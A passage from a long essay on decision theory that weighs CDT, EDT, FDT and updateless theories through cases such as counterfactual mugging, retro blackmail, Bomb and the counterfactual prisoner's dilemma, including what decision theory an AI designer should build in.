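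One could reply that a CDT agent will take care of this by itself. If its designers trust its decisions, they should trust its decision to adopt Son-of-CDT, and if they don't, they have a bigger problem. Those who would rather settle the matter in advance answer that Son-of-CDT is hard to understand, because designers would have to work out what the agent would turn itself into and then how the result would behave. The agent would also need a chance to change before it met a predictor. UDT is meant to remove that need, because the agent acts from the start as if it had already made every useful commitment.

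Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it recommends following some other procedure. Self-effacement may or may not count against CDT as an account of what makes a decision rational, but a designer who accepts CDT only has to recognise that a CDT agent is the wrong thing to build for version A.

### Does Son-of-CDT respect correlations that predate it?

Rob Bensinger debated this with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who has some sympathy for CDT. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a centre of research on updateless theories. He described Son-of-CDT as a strange hybrid that has whatever disposition gets the most utility, except that it treats any copy made before it adopted the rule as independent of itself.

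In Bensinger's example, ten people who reason alike must each choose between watching a film at home, which is mildly pleasant, and voting, which is worth more but only if all ten vote. One of them switched from CDT to Son-of-CDT when she was 20. According to Bensinger, she will cooperate with the others if they think alike about voting because they talked a lot one summer after her twentieth birthday. She won't cooperate if they think alike because of a similar summer before that birthday, or because they all grew up together. Bensinger saw no principled reason to treat the two summers differently.

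Garfinkel doubted that a designer who believes CDT would take such correlations into account at all. He argued that a CDT agent with a twin wouldn't turn itself into a cooperator, because doing so would lower its own payoff without affecting the twin. Bensinger agreed about a twin that already exists. But if someone is going to copy the agent next year, the agent can change the copy by changing itself now, and CDT counts that effect like any other.

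They were both right about twins, but Bensinger's voting example needs a qualification. Under CDT, the woman's switch at 20 must *cause* the others to behave differently. Her switch does this if she wins them over that summer, or if they learn what kind of person she has become and act on it. If all ten merely read the same persuasive book that summer, their votes will match, but her switch will not have caused the others to vote. Son-of-CDT then ignores the correlation, even though it arose after the switch. Garfinkel's doubt is therefore justified for most of the ways people come to think alike.

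Bensinger also argued that Son-of-CDT gets less utility than FDT. Garfinkel replied that this depends on how one calculates the expected utility of adopting a procedure. If one counts only what the adoption causes, Son-of-CDT is the best by definition. It looks worse if one also counts what the adoption is evidence of, or what depends on it in FDT's sense, but a supporter of CDT has already rejected those ways of counting. In version B, counting only what the adoption causes puts the refuser ahead by $50, while the broader ways of counting put the payer ahead by $4,850.

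Garfinkel pointed out that someone who accepts CDT and is building a pair of identical AIs should make them cooperate with each other, since a single design decision causes the behaviour of both. But a twin that already exists, accepts CDT and can modify only itself should make itself defect. Designing an AI and letting it redesign itself can therefore give different results even when designer and AI share the same decision theory and goals. Garfinkel tentatively thought that designers who accept rival theories should mostly build the same things into AI systems, though he became less sure of this as the discussion went on.

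### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's *retro blackmail* problem shows how an AI's chance to redesign itself can come too late. It begins like the case of the stock-trading system, except that the researcher has obtained the system's *original* source code. The system knows this and can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release his virus. He knows it can do this and allows for it in his prediction.

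It would be best for the system to make itself incapable of giving in. The researcher, studying the original code, would work out that this kind of system patches itself, and he would never release the virus. But a CDT agent sees no benefit in the patch. The researcher is reasoning about the old code, and nothing the agent does now can change that code or his conclusions about it. So it considers two possibilities:

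| | Agent without the patch | Agent with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher has concluded that it will give in | Loses $100 million | Loses $150 million |
| Researcher has concluded that it will refuse | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |

The patch never helps, and it costs $50 million if the virus arrives. If *p* is the probability that the researcher expects the agent to give in, the agent's expected loss from patching itself is *p* × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent could consistently be certain that the researcher expects it to give in. The agent would then pay $49 million to prevent someone from installing the patch. The researcher foresees this and collects $100 million.

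An agent that adopts son-of-CDT after the researcher has its code can still be blackmailed, because son-of-CDT, like CDT, treats his copy of the old code as independent of the agent's choice. An agent that uses logical counterfactuals reasons that the version of itself the researcher is studying will consider the same patch and reach the same conclusion. It therefore expects that if it installs the patch, that version will too, and the researcher won't blackmail it.

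Soares and Fallenstein use retro blackmail to answer anyone who would leave decision theory for the AI to work out. They argue that a CDT agent would improve itself in many ways but would resist this improvement, and that anyone who obtained its original code could exploit it. They don't show that a *designer* who accepts CDT has the same weakness. The designer's choice of what to put in the original code is one of the causes of what the researcher later reads there, so a CDT designer who foresaw retro blackmail would write a system that refuses to pay from the start, as in version A. For the system itself, the problem is version B, because the predictor's evidence was already fixed when the system first had a choice.

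This gives a CDT designer a strong reason to settle the matter in advance rather than rely on the AI to repair itself. Even then, the designer is still exposed to a predictor who forecast the design itself, for example from the designer's published work. An EDT or updateless designer may build a system that resists this predictor too, but a CDT designer will treat the forecast as a past event they can't influence.

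### What if the coin landed before the agent existed?

The designer's argument still holds if the coin was tossed long ago, as long as the designer doesn't know the result. If Omega tossed it a million years ago and sealed it in a box, the designer still gives tails a probability of one half. If Omega is going to read the code, a CDT designer still builds an agent that pays.

Benja Fallenstein devised a case in which everyone has always known how the coin landed. Omega says that the toss took place a million years ago and that, on the opposite result, it would have made the sky green. The sky is blue, so you have lost, and Omega asks you to pay. Neither you nor anyone who could have designed you ever lived at a time when the sky's colour was in doubt. In 2010, Fallenstein concluded that you shouldn't pay. If the reason for paying is that you would have wanted to commit beforehand, it doesn't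 apply here, because nobody ever had an incentive to commit.

A CDT designer might still have a reason to build an AI that pays, because although everyone knows that the sky is blue, nobody knows that blue is the losing colour until Omega explains the game. Suppose the designer thinks their AI is equally likely to meet an Omega for which blue loses and one for which blue wins. Suppose also that the second kind reads the AI's code and rewards it if it would have paid the first kind. The designer then has the usual reason to build an AI that pays, but only because the choice of game takes the place of the unseen coin. The argument doesn't apply to an Omega that would always have made blue the losing colour.

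Fallenstein later decided that you should pay even in the original blue-sky case, partly because of an argument about people who don't exist. Suppose the sky had turned green. Nobody would have grown up under a blue sky, but Omega would still have worked out whether such people would pay, and would have rewarded the green-sky people only if the answer was yes. Fallenstein calls these nonexistent blue-sky people "l-zombies", short for logical zombies. Each of them would reason, "I am having experiences, so I exist, so the sky really is blue", and would be wrong. Real blue-sky people reason identically, and there is no way to make only them do so. If everybody who reasons like this refuses to pay, the green-sky people lose their reward.

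This shows that refusing leads to a worse result when we count both possible skies. It doesn't explain why someone standing under a blue sky should count the green one. That person can agree that an l-zombie would be wrong to say "I exist", and reply that they are not an l-zombie. Fallenstein offers the idea as a useful concept and doesn't claim that it is likely to be true.

Fallenstein's other reason was that updating gives absurd advice when an agent's choice is linked to whether it will ever face the situation. The example uses simple updateless decision theory, a toy model from Fallenstein's *SUDT* for questions about an agent's own existence. You wake in the year 2100, and Omega hands you a button that will kill you horribly if you press it. Omega gives you the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted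 that you wouldn't.

Suppose that the two fates were equally likely to begin with and that Omega is right 99% of the time. The probability that humanity has flourished is 99% if you update on having the button and pressing it, and 1% if you update on having it and not pressing it. An agent that compares these figures and cares enough about humanity will press the button, as though doing so could save everyone. An updateless agent won't press it, because humanity's chances are 50% under either policy and a policy of pressing only adds a 50% chance of a horrible death.

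Leaving the button alone is clearly right, but the example is an objection only to updating in a way that treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the past. A CDT agent also updates on having the button, and it leaves the button alone because pressing it can't affect what has already happened to humanity. So the example gives a designer a reason to avoid EDT, but no reason to build an AI that pays under a blue sky if the designer accepts CDT.

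What an agent cares about can also justify paying. *Disentangling four motivations* considers an agent that has preferences about worlds other than the one it observes, perhaps because it believes they are real. If it treats its own choice as evidence of what happens in those worlds, it can have a reason to pay even if it never had a chance to commit to paying. An ordinary CDT agent doesn't have this reason, because paying in a world with a blue sky causes nothing to happen in a world with a green one.

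A designer could also make the AI care partly about the world where the coin fell the other way, valuing a dollar there at a fraction *w* of a dollar in its own world. With a perfect predictor and a fair coin, paying C dollars is worthwhile if *w* × G is greater than C, where G is the reward in the other world. At Nesov's stakes, the AI pays if *w* is above 0.01. If the reward were only $101, it would pay only if *w* were above about 0.99. If *w* were 0.5, the AI would give Omega the $100 in Nesov's case but refuse whenever the reward was less than twice the amount requested.

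## Is it irrational to pay once the coin has landed?

A designer can decide before the coin lands whether an AI will pay, but the agent in Nesov's case was not prepared in this way. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent that can commit in advance to paying should do so, and they disagree only about whether an agent that made no commitment should pay.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives the clearest argument for refusing. Under its principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and none remains once the coin has landed. After tails, paying leaves the agent $100 poorer and refusing costs it nothing, so it should refuse.

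One could object that nobody should be certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever it counts as evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain. Near-certainty is enough in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coin landed heads, in which case paying would secure the $10,000. That possibility adds one cent to the expected value of paying, which still costs $100.

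As commenters under MacAskill's essay pointed out, Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her money once she has reached the city, because she then knows exactly what each choice will bring. MacAskill's view lets him say that refusing is the right act but that the right sort of person to be is one who pays. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker ought to pay can't use Guaranteed Payoffs against paying Omega and needs a narrower objection, such as that someone who pays Omega gains nothing in the world they are in.

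### Bomb

MacAskill illustrates the downside of rejecting his principle with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose. If the simulation chose Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if it chose Left, she put nothing there. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. Nobody else is alive anywhere, your life is happy, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

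CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and take Right. An FDT agent takes Left because it reasons that if its decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers FDT's advice here much less plausible than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

The sum behind the FDT agent's choice is short. Let B be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Then the expected costs of the two policies are:

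Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × B

Take Right: $100

Taking Left is better ex ante unless B is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the value of everything the world produces in a year. Someone who thinks burning is worse than that, or that no sum of money compares with it, should take Right even according to FDT. But anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of a horrible death.

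One commenter suspected that the stakes were distorting people's judgment. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and that choice involves no predictor. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100. But an agent that sees the fine in Left will lose $1,000 by taking Left and only $100 by taking Right. Taking Left is less shocking here, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, so MacAskill's objection doesn't depend on the bomb.

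### Should the original probabilities decide?

Demski replied in comments on MacAskill's essay that the choice in Bomb should be judged by the probabilities given in the problem. He thinks every decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that agents should be judged by how well they deal with that construction. He calls this standard "prior-optimality". Bomb's construction includes the predictor's error rate, so of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100. Demski compares the objection from Bomb to the complaint of a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now thinks the bet was irrational.

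The comparison overlooks that Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when the agent knows what each option will yield. A gambler chooses before the dice fall and can't take the bet back, so the principle doesn't imply that he chose badly. The agent in Bomb chooses after it has seen the bomb, which makes it more like a gambler who has lost but may still keep his stake.

Vaniver, a pseudonymous commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a bet with a good predictor on a coin toss. You win $2 if you call the toss correctly and owe $1 if you don't, but you can back out of paying when you lose. If you win, the predictor pays only if it predicts that you would have paid had you lost. The bet is therefore worth nothing to someone who would back out, and 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents, to someone who would pay. Vaniver offered this as a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs,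 but it is counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. Someone who accepts the principle will again answer that you should commit to paying if you get the chance, and that if you haven't committed, you should back out when you lose.

Demski's reply to Guaranteed Payoffs, then, only restates the updateless view. It does answer another of MacAskill's charges, that FDT is bad at getting utility however one makes that idea precise. Expected utility under the prior is one way to make it precise, and an updateless agent does best by that measure. Demski mainly wanted to show that one can coherently call FDT's choice optimal, even if one prefers a different standard. He also granted that an updateless agent in some sense changes the problem. If MacAskill had described only a choice between burning to death and losing $100, with no predictor and no error rate, an FDT agent would take Right. CDT and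 EDT agents treat that choice and Bomb alike.

Demski defended his standard by arguing that when CDT and EDT agents can choose a procedure for later problems, they often choose something closer to FDT, whereas an FDT agent chooses FDT again. But this is the designer's argument again, so DiGiovanni's doubt still applies. What an agent would install beforehand may not settle what it should do now.

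MacAskill had another objection to judging by the prior. Suppose you are choosing between an avocado and a hummus sandwich. You used to think you preferred avocado, but you have now tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that avocado is the better choice by your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answered that the prior ranks policies, and that a policy can take account of what you taste. Suppose your prior gave a 70% chance that you would prefer avocado, and that eating the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and eating the other 0. Always choosing avocado is then worth 0.7, always choosing hummus 0.3, and choosing whichever you turn out to prefer 1. So the best policy under the prior is to choose hummus if you find you prefer it. This fully answers the sandwich example, because nobody rewards you in one case for what you would have eaten in the other, and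 so the policy that looks best beforehand also looks best afterwards.

### What does the simulated agent see?

Wei Dai thought that a version of Bomb counts against UDT, at least as a theory for humans. His comment on the essay begins with whether the simulated you sees a bomb in Left, a detail MacAskill didn't specify.

Suppose the simulation sees no bomb in Left. It then takes Left, since there is no point in paying $100 to avoid an empty box, and the predictor leaves the bomb out. If you do see a bomb, you know she has made one of her rare mistakes. The best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb, which costs $100 once in a trillion trillion times and otherwise nothing. An updateless agent who sees the bomb therefore takes Right, as CDT also recommends.

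Now suppose that the simulation does see a bomb, so anyone who sees one might be the simulation. Dai imagines a self-centred person who cares what happens to them but not to any copy. This person reasons that if they are the simulation, they will stop existing as soon as they choose, so the choice makes no difference to them. If they are real, taking Left will burn them to death. They should therefore take Right. UDT can't give this answer, because an updateless agent assigns value to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one of the copies as "me", so the agent has to care about its copies as much as about itself.

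A commenter objected that the same person would have wanted to bind themselves to taking Left before they opened their eyes. Dai agreed, but he thought the person could reply that they had never bound themselves. He didn't know how to answer that without showing that self-centred values are somehow mistaken. The commenter then suggested that the person could adopt UDT on seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who have seen one. Dai saw nothing wrong with this, except that the person would no longer have the values they started with.

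In Dai's view, it makes no sense to give an AI self-centred values, so this version of Bomb is no objection to building an updateless AI. Leaving out those values removes one reason an AI might have for refusing Omega, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to pay. Consider an AI that wants as many mosquito nets as possible to reach people who need them and doesn't care who buys them. After the coin lands tails, it knows that paying Omega would leave $100 less for nets and produce no extra nets anywhere in the world it believes in. Such an AI doesn't favour one copy of itself over another, but it can still give no weight to a heads outcome that it knows didn't happen.

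### Schwarz's cases

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz objects to FDT by describing cases in which he thinks its advice is plainly wrong, rather than by appealing to a general principle. In one, you have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options.

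Whether an FDT agent would refuse depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing R dollars, that she misjudges people with probability *e*, and that she blackmails exactly those she expects to pay. A policy of paying costs (1 − *e*) × $1 on average, and a policy of refusing costs *e* × R, so refusing is better only if *e* is less than 1/(R + 1). If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, she must misjudge fewer than about one person in a million. If she were wrong 1% of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, and an FDT agent would hand over the dollar. So when ruin is this bad, an FDT agent refuses only if refusers are almost never blackmailed, and one who is blackmailed has been extraordinarily unlucky, like someone who would take Left in Bomb and finds a bomb there.

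The reader artifax made the corresponding point under Schwarz's post, that situations in which CDT agents do better are less likely to arise than situations in which FDT agents do better. Schwarz conceded that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but admitted that he couldn't prove this was the right test. He had already said that neither side could establish its verdict on the blackmail case from neutral premises.

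Schwarz also uses a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone, who each care only about their own sentence. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If the clone stays silent with probability *p*, confessing shortens Twinky's expected sentence by *p* + 5(1 − *p*) years, so a CDT agent confesses whatever *p* is. Lewis showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that such a dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, and he too considered it rational to confess.

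The best reply is that Twinky and her clone will almost certainly do the same thing, so she should compare one year with five. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), two agents can cooperate rationally if they share a decision algorithm, even if the rest of their minds differ. An EDT agent stays silent for a similar reason, although it updates on everything it knows. The clone case therefore separates CDT from its rivals, but someone could stay silent there and still refuse to pay Omega.

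Transparent Newcomb is closer to counterfactual mugging, because EDT agents, like CDT agents, take both boxes. Schwarz agrees with them, and the dispute is similar to the one over blackmail. Agents who reason this way seldom see the million, but an agent who can see it gains nothing by taking only one box.

Another of Schwarz's cases involves no predictor. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, your father might well not have had any, and you would not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in the same position remains childless and has a much better life.

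Artifax replied that if the choice was exactly the same, your father must have reasoned about *his* father in the same way, and so on back through the generations. Somebody at the start of the line had no such reason to have children, so no FDT agent could face the problem. This reply works only if every generation followed FDT without error. Schwarz said he had meant the link between father and child to be only probable, and he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The case is strong because the agent accepts a miserable life to secure an existence it already has, a result that a consistent defender of updateless choice has to accept.

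Schwarz agrees that agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins can be useful, but he would get them by changing what they care about. If Twinky minds her clone's prison sentence as much as her own, she will stay silent even if she follows CDT. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather expose the blackmailer than pay her. In counterfactual mugging, the corresponding change is to make an AI care to some degree, the weight *w* in the earlier calculation, about the branch where the coin came up heads.

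### Does any fact settle which algorithm a system is running?

FDT treats the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice as outputs of the same algorithm, but MacAskill argues that physical facts don't determine whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and only then. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary. If so, it is also arbitrary whether a predictor is running your algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice.

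One of his readers replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their parts and steps correspond one to one. This correspondence is enough for the theory. Even if your simulation answers in French, you can still work out what happens when you say "two boxes" and it says "deux boîtes". Another reader later proposed using the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, on which a system implements an algorithm if the causal relations among its states match the algorithm's steps. On that account, the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

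This deals with the calculators, but MacAskill had also anticipated the opposite problem. Most accounts of computation allow a physical process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to correspond to your decision procedure, an FDT agent supposing a different choice would also have to suppose a different economy. Demski accepted that a good account must rule this out and that nobody has one yet, but he thought we need one anyway, for example to say which systems can suffer. He also pointed out that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as partly subjective, though he granted that less indeterminacy is better.

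Even when it is clear which algorithm everyone is running, FDT may not give the answer its supporters want. Suppose Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem, the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at your nationality. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent should treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although Newcomb's problem was supposed to show the attraction of taking one. Several commenters were happy to take both, because a Scot who does so will still be a Scot and will still get the million. MacAskill adds that one could turn a mere correlation into a real predictor in tiny steps, and FDT's advice would change at one of them. Vaniver answered that this happens whenever an agent picks the best option. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, at some point a guest will switch to another.

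These difficulties, like the missing account of logical counterfactuals, do little to weaken the argument for paying Omega, because Nesov stipulates the link between the agent's policy and Omega's forecast.

### The case against FDT in 2026

In June 2026, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the whole case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. His main complaint is that FDT has no content, because it relies on logical counterfactuals. He thinks there can be no fact about how other functions would differ if an agent's decision function returned a different output. The answer might be clear if the predictor ran an exact copy of the agent, but a realistic predictor would run something only similar. He therefore thinks FDT gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem.

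A defender of FDT could replace the impossible supposition with ordinary probabilities. The agent would ask how much it would expect to get if it learned, before learning anything else, that its algorithm chooses a certain act. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this repair turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. The repaired theory recommends taking one box, since learning that your algorithm does so suggests that you lack the gene, but FDT was meant to ignore such correlations.

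The objection is a good one against FDT, but it doesn't weaken the case for paying. FDT's supporters can switch to updateless EDT, which is well defined and also recommends paying Omega. It does so because learning before the toss that your algorithm pays would raise your expected winnings from $0 to $4,950.

Bentham's Bulldog also offers his own case, in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if it forecasts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. An FDT agent that wakes will cut off its leg thirty years later, because agents who would do so have a 99.9% chance of waking and the others have a 0.1% chance. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because by then you are already awake.

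The best reply is that the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of rescue and a leg in place of $1,000. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg needs to explain why the cases differ, and the greater loss or longer delay doesn't obviously explain it. But someone who would keep the $1,000 can consistently keep the leg too.

Some defenders of FDT answer such cases by saying you can't tell whether you are the person or the predictor's simulation. Bentham's Bulldog responds that he is conscious, and that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. This response is weaker than it looks, because if consciousness affects a person's decisions, an unconscious simulation should predict them less accurately. If it doesn't, the simulation will reason the same way, including the inference "I am conscious, so I am real". He also argues, more convincingly, that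 a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care about the person outside, which is close to Dai's point about self-centred values.

MacAskill also rejects the claim that FDT agents get more utility, because each theory has a different standard for which utility counts. CDT agents get the most utility of the kind their acts cause, and EDT agents get the most of the kind their acts are evidence for. In his Bomb case, the FDT agent dies while the others lose only $100. One could also invent a world in which people are punished for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by considering only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. But Schwarz had already objected that a supporter of CDT can say Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this standard, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

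Bentham's Bulldog concedes that something like FDT may describe the dispositions it is good to have, but denies that acting on them is always rational. Nine days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) built on a similar distinction. It keeps the practical recommendations but explains them as a way of cooperating with one's past self. One reader didn't want to give up the word "rational", and was reluctant to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational while a simpler account might still be possible.

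### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A payer in counterfactual mugging is worse off after tails, and every version of the case for refusing relies on this. Chris Leong and cousin_it independently devised a variant in which payers are better off however the coin lands. Leong restates it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega, here a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells you the result. Whichever way it lands, Omega asks you for $100. It also gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the *other* way. An agent has four possible policies:

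| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Suppose a CDT agent sees heads. Whether it gets the $10,000 depends on what it would have done on tails, which it can't affect now. If the chance of getting the money is *q*, paying is worth $10,000*q* − $100 and refusing is worth $10,000*q*, so the agent refuses. It would have refused on tails for the same reason, so Omega gives it nothing.

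Considering whole policies doesn't help such an agent if it still counts only the branch it is in. After heads, the best policy by that measure is to pay only on tails, which brings $10,000, and after tails it is to pay only on heads. So the agent refuses whichever way the coin lands and gets $0. An updateless agent gives each branch half the weight, so it pays on either result and ends up with $9,900.

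The variant thus shows that ignoring what you would have done had the coin landed the other way can cost you money in the real world. But an agent can avoid that loss without becoming updateless. Heads and tails differ here only in name, so an agent that pays on heads has excellent evidence that it would have paid on tails. An EDT agent that has fully updated on heads will therefore pay to get $10,000 in the world it knows it is in. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, it has no such sum to gain after tails, so it can refuse there and pay in Leong's case without contradicting itself.

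This reasoning is only slightly weaker when the two sides of the coin are less alike. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. An agent that pays $100 might still have refused to pay $200. But after heads, an EDT agent will pay if doing so raises the probability that it would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is $100. After tails, it needs a rise of more than two points. So an agent that updates on the coin flip will refuse only if it sees almost no connection between its two choices.

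In Leong's refined version, which has higher stakes, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have chosen had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains all this, tells you how the coin landed, and asks for $1. If it predicted that you wouldn't have paid, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. Payers lose $1 and refusers lose $1 million, whichever way the coin lands. Leong is challenging the assumption that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it has observed that they aren't actual. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant finds this assumption in every argument for utility theory he knows of.

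One reader insisted that he would refuse, since he could suffer the damage only through a hypothetical self who doesn't exist. Another pointed out that Omega would predict this refusal and punish him for it. A third asked why the new version should persuade supporters of CDT, who already know that they lose when Omega designs the game. They can answer as they do in Newcomb's problem, that Omega is rewarding people for choosing badly. Neither version is a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs, because that principle covers only agents with no uncertainty, and here the agent doesn't know what Omega has predicted. In counterfactual mugging, the principle does apply once the coin has landed tails, because the agent then knows everything that affects its payoff.

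## Which philosophers have defended agents that pay?

Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent should judge an act by everything it now knows. Some academic philosophers had rejected this approach more than twenty years before Nesov's post, so philosophers aren't all on one side of the dispute over paying. Nor do they all accept CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer.

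Four philosophers have proposed rules under which an agent may have to accept a loss it could avoid. The works that propose these rules don't mention counterfactual mugging, so everything below about what the rules imply for Omega's request is an inference, and the implications differ from rule to rule.

### Gauthier's dispositions and Parfit's reply

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that keeping an agreement can be rational even when breaking it would yield more utility. A "straightforward maximiser" always performs the act with the highest expected utility. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even if she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is rational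 too.

The argument works only if people can recognise each other's dispositions. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings 2 each, mutual defection brings 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the victim gets 0. Suppose everyone you meet is a constrained maximiser, and each player independently reads the other correctly with probability R. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 when the other player reads her correctly and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2R. A constrained maximiser averages 1 + R rather than the full 2, because she sometimes mistakes another constrained maximiser for a straightforward one or is mistaken for one herself. Constrained maximisers therefore do better on average when R is above two thirds.

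The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates the idea so that it covers choices with no bargaining partner. On his version, an agent should now follow the plan that would have maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Greene points out that Gauthier never specified which earlier time to use. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if we evaluate plans from any time before the prediction, but both boxes if we evaluate them from any time after it. Omega's coin raises the same difficulty, since the agent should pay if we evaluate plans from before the toss and refuse if we evaluate them from after it.

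By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the view that carrying out a plan is rational only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. The hitchhiker still pays, because without her commitment she would be dead. But someone who pays Omega after tails is $100 worse off than if she had never committed to paying, so the revised rule tells her to refuse. She is in the same position as someone whose threat has failed to deter an attack, and Greene notes that agents who follow Gauthier's later rule do badly in problems about threats. The rule thus separates Demski's all-upside cases from his mixed-upside ones.

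Derek Parfit argued that an act can be irrational even when it was rational to acquire the disposition that produces it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to shoot Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, and he begs the robber to go ahead, so threatening him is now pointless. Taking the drug was rational, but what Parfit does under its influence is still irrational. He called this "rational irrationality".

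A supporter of Gauthier could answer that the drugged man isn't weighing reasons at all, whereas a constrained maximiser is. Parfit's second argument avoids this objection. It might benefit someone to believe that ignoring threats is always rational, but that wouldn't make the belief true. Someone can therefore have every reason to become a person who pays Omega, and to believe that paying is rational, even if it isn't. Gauthier's inference therefore fails, though some other argument might still show that paying is rational.

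### Resolutions and the power to bind oneself

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) relies on a commitment that the agent has actually made. His "resolute chooser" settles on the best plan and later acts on that resolve, even if a fresh calculation would favour something else. McClennen called his book "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". An agent who can't choose resolutely has to give up some gains or pay for devices that bind her later choices.

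Greene compares the resolution to an anchor that the agent drops when she recognises the best plan. If Omega explained the game before tossing the coin, a resolute chooser would resolve to pay and then hand over the $100 on tails. In Nesov's version, she first hears of the game after the toss. She has made no resolution, so under McClennen's rule she should refuse. Greene makes this objection about the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which people usually learn of the prediction only when someone offers them the boxes.

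She might have resolved years ago to honour every commitment she would have wanted to make, in which case she would pay even if she had never heard of Omega. But then whether she ought to pay would depend on whether she had ever thought about such games. Two people could have the same evidence, goals and $100 at stake, yet under McClennen's rule one should pay and the other should refuse.

Defenders of standard theory say that the agent who couldn't commit reasons correctly but is unlucky. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue this in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden.

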